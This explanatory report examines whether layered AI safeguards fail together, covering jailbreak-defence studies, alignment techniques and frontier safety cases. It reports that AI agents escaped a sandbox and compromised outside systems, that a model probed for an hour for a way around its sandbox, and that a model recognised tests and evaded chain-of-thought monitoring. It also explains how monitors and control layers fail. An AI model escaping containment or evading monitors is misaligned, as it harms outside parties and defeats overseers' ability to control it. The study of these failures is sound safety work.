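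Different companies may train their models on much of the same public material, or build on the same earlier model. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap when one model checks another's work. The analyst divides the checker's miss rate on the other model's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted mistakes. Suppose the checker misses 10% of planted mistakes but 30% of those a coding model made itself. The ratio is 3, and a safety case should credit the checker with a miss rate of 30%.

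Fixed rules, mathematical proofs and tools that detect particular programming faults do not learn from the same material. Ghanem argues that they can restore independence for the faults they cover, but that their weakness is limited coverage. The rules in Yang's study fit this description. They failed almost independently of the judges on the pooled actions, but missed most of the dangerous actions in areas where nobody had written rules.

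### Three questions about the same safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting its attempts to each safeguard. They ran the full test three times.

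| Safeguard | What it does | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% |
| Anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 73% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 75% |
| Refusal prompt | Instructs the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% |
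| Vote on altered copies | Runs several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate AI model to classify requests and answers | 3% |

An AI grader decided which attempts had succeeded, and its verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated judgments. This inconsistency is enough to make the difference between 72% and 75% uncertain, but it cannot explain the guard model's result.

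Analysts can ask three questions about how such safeguards fail together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

| Question | What stays the same | What the answer is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the opponent get the same harmful requests past two safeguards, attacking each separately? | The request, but not its wording | Finding requests that are vulnerable everywhere |
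| Do two safeguards fail on identical text? | The exact input | Calculating their joint failure probability |
| How often does an opponent who attacks the complete stack succeed? | Nothing | Estimating the risk in use |

Suppose an attacker can get each of 100 requests past safeguard A with one wording and past safeguard B with another, but each safeguard blocks every wording that beats the other. Then 100% of the requests that get past A can also get past B, but the probability that both safeguards fail on any one of those texts is zero.

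On the same harmful requests, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model. Most of this overlap cannot be attributed to the safeguards, because the results of three attack runs against the model without any safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. Only five of the fifteen safeguard pairs exceeded this, by at most 0.026, and the figure for the unprotected runs varied by 0.094. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the experiment cannot trace the safeguards' common failures to the particular pairs, not that the safeguards are independent.

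Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 inputs. Four of the safeguards left the model's answer unchanged on at least 770 inputs. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. An analyst who had not also tested the unprotected model might have looked for a flaw shared by the two safeguards.

A safeguard that blocks many inputs may still deserve little credit. On Llama-2-7B, another small model from 2023 that refuses harmful requests more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 inputs. Results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. A safety case should count the successful attempts that a safeguard prevents rather than rely on its block rate, which was 64% here.

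Attacks on complete stacks gave the least encouraging results. For six safeguards without the guard model, multiplying the separate success rates on Vicuna predicts that 14% of attempts get through all six. In fact, 47% of requests succeeded against every one of the six when each was attacked separately. When the opponent attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. Adding the other five therefore reduced the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. On Llama-2, 6.3% of attempts got through the six, compared with 5.3% for the best single safeguard, so the combination showed no sign of any gain.

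On Vicuna, 2.3% of attempts got through all seven safeguards, including the guard model. The guard model alone let through 3%, and the difference is too small to show that the other six helped.

Safeguards can also change what other safeguards receive. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions, and the vote on altered copies changes the request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard separately on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. Replacing one safeguard may therefore change how the others behave, which a calculation from separate failure rates would not account for.

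### When the opponent adapts

The failure probability of a tank's high-level switch is an average over the deliveries that happen to need it. Nobody arranges deliveries to defeat the switch, so past deliveries are a reasonable guide to future ones. With a safeguard around an AI model, however, an opponent chooses the inputs and can learn from each result, so the failure rate depends on the opponent's method and persistence as well as on the safeguard.

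Suppose a stack misses 1.3% of dangerous inputs, like the rules and the judge in Yang's study. If an opponent can make 100 attempts, each with an independent 1.3% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73

An opponent who repeats whatever succeeded may get through every time, even though the safeguards have not changed. Yang's actions came from fixed collections, so the 1.3% figure does not apply to someone who knows the rules and avoids them. The rules would miss everything that person did, leaving only the judge to catch it. If the judge did no better than before, the joint miss rate would be at least 10.5%.

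Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment on Vicuna with a second automated attacker that used a different method and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. As one would expect with fewer attempts, it was less successful than the first against the unprotected model and most of the safeguards, but it was much more successful against the guard model.

| Safeguard | First opponent succeeded | Second opponent succeeded |
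|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Vote on altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Whether one safeguard can be credited as equivalent to another can depend on the opponent. When each safeguard is used alone, replacing the refusal prompt with the guard model cuts the first opponent's success rate from 75% to 3% but raises the second's from 7% to 19%. An operator who tested only against the first opponent would confidently make the replacement and miss the increase for the second.

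Other safeguards varied just as much. The likelihood filter blocked every input in one fixed set of attacks but none of those from the first opponent. On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but it blocked none of 300 after the opponent adapted to it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore say that a stack's diversity depends jointly on the stack, the opponent and the AI model. They recommend naming the opponent with every estimate, and treating results from a weak opponent as an upper limit on diversity. Models of shared difficulty, such as Eckhardt and Lee's, average over a fixed distribution of inputs, but an opponent who changes tactics changes the inputs to the safeguards, and so changes the average.

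The study covers two small models, single exchanges and two automated opponents, so its percentages may not apply to the most capable current models. Its method also works best on weak safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks nearly everything has too few failures to measure whether they coincide with those of other safeguards.

### Training methods with the same weak points

The safeguards so far act around a finished model. Developers also rely on alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing a model so that it behaves as people intend. If these worked perfectly, the model would not become an opponent itself. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether seven such techniques would fail under the same conditions:

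- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.
- AI feedback: another model supplies the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
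- Iterated amplification: a person divides a task among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from their combined work.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat it. Their table gives these results.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
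| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
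| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) have almost the same weak points, so using all three gives less protection than three techniques that fail independently would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last row lists both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

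The ratings are tentative judgements, and some conflict with Dung and Mai's discussion. They describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but it appears in neither of those rows. They also count extreme abilities as a problem for Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear. And they say the problem in the last row does not apply to representation engineering.

Dung and Mai point out that when ten techniques each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

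The table contains no probabilities, so it cannot show where the real techniques lie between these extremes. To calculate a joint failure probability, as in the earlier example of stuck valves and power losses, researchers would need to estimate how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it. The table does show where to look for common causes, as an engineer's list of shared power supplies and cable routes does.

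### Many weak layers against a capable opponent

One objection to comparing failure conditions in this way is that a capable opponent can create a correlation between them. Conditions that seldom coincide by accident may coincide because an AI system or a hostile government brings them about together. In a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) makes the related argument that an intelligent opponent can look for the weakest point in each weak layer, and a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of such layers with little extra effort. For example, an organisation cannot stop a state that has access to unknown software flaws by installing more ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs. In such cases OscarD would prefer one highly secure layer.

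Independence matters when an operator proposes several weak layers in place of a strong one. Suppose the strong layer misses 1% of attempts. Ten layers that each miss 63% would together also miss about 1% if they failed independently, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. But if an opponent finds one approach that gets past all ten, the strong layer might still have stopped it.

However, OscarD also argues that layers with only a small chance of stopping an attack are still very useful if their failures are uncorrelated or less correlated. If an attack defeats eight of the ten layers but leaves the other two unaffected and independent, it succeeds 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 40% of the time. That is far worse than the 1% for ten independent layers, but better than having only the eight defeated layers.

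Studies of overlap are still useful when an opponent may be capable. If two layers already fail on the same inputs by chance, an opponent with no special skill can pick inputs at random from the test set and defeat both layers at the measured joint failure rate. A safety case can therefore treat that rate as the minimum success rate for an opponent with access to similar inputs, and test how much a determined opponent can raise it.

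A weak layer can also help by delaying an opponent or alerting the defenders, as OscarD points out. Take the stack that misses 1.3% of attempts, and suppose the opponent may try as often as they like. They will eventually succeed. Now suppose that each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of leading staff to close the opponent's account for good. The chance of success before that happens is

0.013 / (0.013 + 0.987 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21

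The monitoring has reduced the opponent's chance of ever succeeding from near certainty to about one in five, although it has not stopped any individual attempt. It would help much less if the opponent could easily open new accounts.

In the comments on the post, zeshen objected that safety engineers add barriers because no barrier is perfect, and don't treat the extra barriers as a reason to accept weaker ones. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. For a safety case about a superintelligent system, OscarD would prefer one strong argument that people can check step by step to many vaguer ones, but conceded that such a strong argument is hard to find and may contain a flaw nobody has foreseen.

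## Replacing one safeguard by another in a frontier AI safety case

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers have begun to write safety cases during training, before anyone knows how the finished model will behave. They therefore use some safety layers to make up for uncertainty about others, and each time they do so they claim, explicitly or not, that one layer is equivalent to another.

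### How reliance changes from stage to stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company behind ChatGPT published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers.

| Layer | What it does | When OpenAI relies on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful or unauthorised | Deployment |
| Sandboxing | Confines the model to an isolated computing environment | Training |
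| Blocking safeguards | Stop particular requests or actions | Deployment |
| Monitoring | Detects worrying behaviour so that somebody can intervene | Training, but also later |

During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. Once employees start using the model, they can connect it to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems. OpenAI therefore relies more at that stage on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

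OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it to the next stage, and all the reviewers belong to the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

There are good reasons to rely less on alignment and more on a sandbox. Training keeps changing the model, so its good behaviour last week is weak evidence of how it will behave next week, while a sandbox stays the same unless somebody alters it. But alignment reduces how often a model tries to do harm, whereas a sandbox limits the harm it can do when it tries. Replacing one with the other resembles the trade-off in nuclear safety between preventing accidents and containing them.

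OpenAI does not claim that its safety cases can yet settle such questions rigorously. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It expects the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match because models develop new, complex behaviour at each level of capability.

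OpenAI nevertheless requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An outsider therefore can't assume that an approved case meets the standards of other industries.

### What evidence of alignment is for

Suppose a developer's safety case contains this claim: "During training, sandboxing plus monitoring can stand in for evidence of alignment." OpenAI does not go this far. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. The claim is still worth assessing because it would offer a shortcut to a developer under time pressure.

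Evidence of alignment supports the claim that a model will seldom try to cause harm during training, and it also helps the developer judge whether training is producing a model that people can trust later. Sandboxing and monitoring might replace this evidence for the first purpose. A sandbox does not help with the second, because a model kept off the internet can still learn to deceive whoever grades its work.

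The developer plans to rely more on alignment after training. If it skips the evidence now, it will need the same evidence before employees can use the model, so the claim only postpones part of the work.

Monitoring produces some evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking the monitors' warnings during reinforcement learning to find new kinds of misbehaviour. But this evidence can be double counted. If the monitors miss a problem, the developer may conclude both that the model is well aligned and that the monitors are working.

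The evidence of alignment is imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. A replacement can match weak evidence fairly easily and still leave the risk too high, so an assessor should also compare the remaining risk with a fixed limit.

### Which scenarios the replacement covers

An assessor can narrow the claim to harm during the training run and then check it one scenario at a time.

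| Scenario | Does sandboxing help? | Does monitoring help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the internet and attacks another organisation | Yes, unless the model gets out | Yes, if somebody stops it before the attack succeeds |
| The model sends a question to an outside service | Yes, unless the model gets out | Perhaps too late, because a reply can arrive in seconds |
| The model sabotages research work inside the sandbox | No | Yes, if the monitors recognise the sabotage |
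| The model learns to behave well only when it thinks somebody is watching | No | Only if its reasoning or actions reveal this |

Sandboxing does little in the last two scenarios, so monitoring is effectively the only layer there. A safety case that credited both sandboxing and monitoring in all four scenarios would overstate the protection in those two.

Task length also affects how reliable the sandbox is. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour looking for a way around its sandbox to complete an upload, a point at which earlier models had given up. The same sandbox can therefore have a higher PFD with a more persistent model. OpenAI also warns that checking individual actions is no longer enough for such models, because monitors need to track the purpose of the whole sequence of actions.

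### The escape in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full abilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations.

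Because the monitors were not running, the incident does not show how well they detect an escape. It does show why coverage belongs in the PFD. Suppose that monitors miss 5% of the dangerous attempts they can see, and that 10% of attempts happen in jobs without monitoring. The PFD is

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145

which is almost three times the figure for the monitors alone. If half the attempts happen in unmonitored jobs, the PFD rises to about 0.53. Attempts may well concentrate there, as they did in July, when the unmonitored jobs were tests of hacking ability. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

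### Detection and response in September 2026

Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and that the monitors were on this time.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The model receives its first reply from outside | 0 |
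| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues a top-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person confirms the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

The activity was detected quickly, but staff were slow to stop it. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, they were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That would have meant stopping by 10:32, two hours earlier than they did. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and that this caused confusion about whether to stop it.

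An assessor could count the events of September as a success for the detector but not for the whole layer. OpenAI afterwards halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system that the company has since introduced. It cuts off a job's access to the model without relying on the job to shut itself down. If the stop system fails, output is blocked. The maximum delay is 35 seconds, but Infobae points out that this excludes the time a monitor or a person takes to detect a problem and decide to act.

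If somebody had used such a system as soon as the person confirmed the alert, the September model would have had outside contact for about 16 minutes instead of 164. An automatic stop at the alert would have reduced this to about 13 minutes. OpenAI now stops jobs automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

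Whether 13 minutes is fast enough depends on the scenario. It would be too slow to prevent a model from receiving outside help, because the first reply had already arrived by then. It could be fast enough to prevent an attack that takes many hours to prepare.

### Why a replay proves less than a blind test

OpenAI checked its expanded monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result suggests the monitors could have given staff enough time to intervene, but for several reasons it is weaker evidence than a blind test.

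OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitors. Even if nobody deliberately adjusted them to this incident, what OpenAI learned from it probably influenced what they detect. Similarly, the fixed rules in Yang's study of AI agents did far worse on unfamiliar actions than on the collections used to develop them.

Recorded agents also cannot react, whereas agents in a real run might try something else if they noticed the monitors or lost access to part of their environment. The replay tested whether the alert would have gone out, but not whether staff would have acted on it. The delay in September shows that a run can continue even after an early alert.

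One incident also provides almost no evidence about the miss rate. By the same arithmetic as for a clean test record, one detection is consistent, at the 95% level, with a miss rate as high as 95%. Adding the September detection lowers this only to about 78%, and even that figure wrongly assumes the two incidents are random samples. The July incident was in the test because people had already discovered it, and if the monitors had missed the September escape, it might never have been recorded.

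The September escape is still the better evidence, because it was a live escape that the monitors detected, not a test case chosen by their designers. More cases like it would help. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that is right, an assessor should ask what the monitors did in the other 79.

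In a blind test, people who did not build the monitors would devise new escape attempts and hide them among ordinary jobs. Neither the monitors' designers nor the staff who respond to alerts would know which jobs were escape attempts. If the monitors caught all of 60 varied attempts in time, the upper limit on their miss rate would be about 5%. The ordinary jobs would show how often the monitors raise false alarms. A replay of a single incident cannot show this, because a monitor that flagged everything would pass it.

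Besides replays, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report an outside test that found weaknesses in the monitors as they stood by 21 July. The test did not cover the later changes.

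### What could defeat both layers

Skill at hacking is an obvious shared cause of failure, because a model that can break out of a sandbox may also be able to interfere with its monitors. According to the OpenAI framework, a model that can bypass safeguards such as sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

Another shared cause is a model's ability to recognise tests and hide its intentions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Recognising evaluations weakens the evidence of alignment, and evading monitoring weakens one of the measures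 proposed to replace that evidence.

The monitors may share weaknesses with the models they watch. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defence against other models. Yang's measurements of AI judges are a reason to check whether such monitors miss the same things.

OpenAI's monitoring has several stages, but an assessor should count them as one layer. Simple detectors look at everything and pass suspicious activity on to more thorough reviewers, which decide whether to alert a person. A case that an early stage dismisses may never reach the later ones. If each of three stages passes on 95% of real problems, the system catches

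0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

of them and misses 14%. Multiplying the three miss rates, as if any one stage could raise the alarm, would give about one in 8,000. OpenAI reduces this weakness by also sending on a random sample of the activity that the first detectors do not flag.

### Putting the claim to a numerical test

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that evidence of alignment would show that a model seriously tries to break out in no more than one training run in a hundred. The existing sandbox fails to contain one attempt in ten, and there is no monitoring. Harmful escapes then happen in

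0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one run in a thousand. Without the evidence, a cautious assessor has to assume an attempt in every run. The proposed sandbox and monitoring must therefore fail together on no more than one attempt in a thousand.

The developer calculates that the improved sandbox fails on 2% of attempts and that monitoring fails to prevent harm in 5% of cases. If these failures were independent, the joint failure probability would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the claim would just hold. But the monitors need to work on the attempts that beat the sandbox, and these probably come from the most capable or persistent models. If monitoring fails on half of them, the joint failure probability is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times as high as under independence.

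The two incidents cannot supply the figures that a real version of this calculation needs:

- how often the sandbox contains a determined attempt
- how often monitoring fails to prevent harm after the sandbox has failed
- what share of risky jobs the monitors cover
- how many attempts there have been, including unsuccessful ones
- how often staff receive false alarms, which could make them slower to respond

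CIOL notes that OpenAI has not released independent performance results for its stop system, and has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to interventions. Diario TI found no published independent validation of the July replay.

An assessor should therefore reject the claim as written. It could be reasonable to make the narrower claim that containment may temporarily make up for incomplete evidence that the model will not try to harm outsiders, provided the environment is offline, every job is monitored and the automatic stop works. The developer would still need evidence of alignment before it let employees use the model more freely. It would also have to review the claim whenever the model became significantly more capable, because the model would then be harder to contain and monitor.

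The developer could also reduce the exposure. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A smaller run may still be dangerous, but the developer can learn from it before committing to a more capable model.

### Who checks the proof

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will test four claims, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

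- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions
- rigorous tests do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The first three claims concern alignment and the last concerns monitoring, so Apollo's work could provide evidence about both safeguards in the proposed exchange. If the reasoning proved hard to detect, the lack of observed attempts during internal use would also be less reassuring.

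The assessors' access is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

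Talking to employees matters for this claim because documents may describe how an automatic stop should work, while the staff on duty know what they did when it failed. At Buncefield, the supervisors knew about gauge faults that nobody recorded in the defect log.

### What developers' rules say about alternatives

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like the risk test for replacing relief valves, this standard compares the remaining risk with an acceptable level rather than with the old safeguard. Like the payment card rules, it gives no figure for that level.

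The framework is stricter about some shared causes. If a model with dangerous capabilities also shows an ability or tendency to undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards must be "robust" to that ability or tendency. If a model may be hiding its abilities in tests, OpenAI must work around this or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Both rules would prevent a developer from taking sandbox or monitoring test results at face value.

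The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity, it paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let others continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the original commitment as pausing model development at that threshold.

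The partial pause can be consistent with the rule if the stricter requirements are the standards the framework called for. But in that case, OpenAI both wrote the new standards and decided they were sufficient. In August, it said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had its own commitment to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to put adequate safeguards in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

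Anthropic has also made a substitution claim. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require one. Because a pause removes the occasions on which a safeguard could fail, an assessor would need to know how often the guardrails fail before treating the two as equivalent. The same article reports that every major AI laboratory had recently disclosed cyber incidents.

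OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company says that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include being unable to shut down a model reliably. Under this definition, the failure of the automatic stop in September would matter to an assessor, even though staff eventually stopped the run by hand.

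OpenAI has also proposed an industry-wide rule that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer could meet this threshold without showing that the model is aligned.

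### Whether these are really safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart from the established practice they are said to build on. Supporters often cite the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a reason to use them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods that made them useful there.

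Feakins and colleagues' main criticism concerns timing. Engineers normally build a safety case from the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Writers on AI concentrate on the decision to deploy, and tend to argue that a model is safe because tests have found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and not merely because it did not crash in tests.

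The July incident supports this criticism. The harm happened during internal evaluation, before any deployment, so a safety case that began at deployment would not have covered it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the criticism because they apply to training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case into separate parts for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. If a developer relies on containment in training and on alignment afterwards, a reviewer who sees only one stage may not notice that nobody produced the evidence of alignment.

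They also find misuse of established methods. One published AI safety case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. The September incident shows why that argument matters. Evidence that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes supports the claim that a model cannot do harm only if somebody also explains why the alert leads to a stop in time.

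Another danger is "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues cite a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They respond that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and they think existing AI tests could form an important part of one.

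The argument for proceeding with imperfect safety cases starts from the lack of an alternative. Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Unless somebody stops them, developers will continue training before such explanations meet nuclear safety standards. Anews reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards.

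Even a rough safety case can expose a missing layer, without probabilities or agreement on the best notation. Anyone who had to list the protections around the July evaluations and the scenarios each one covered could have seen that the monitors were off.

The benefit of requiring a safety case depends on whether a bad one can stop a training run. A developer could provide evidence of this by publishing how many cases its reviewers had rejected or sent back, and what changed as a result. If reviewers approve every case, the requirement may improve documentation without reducing risk.
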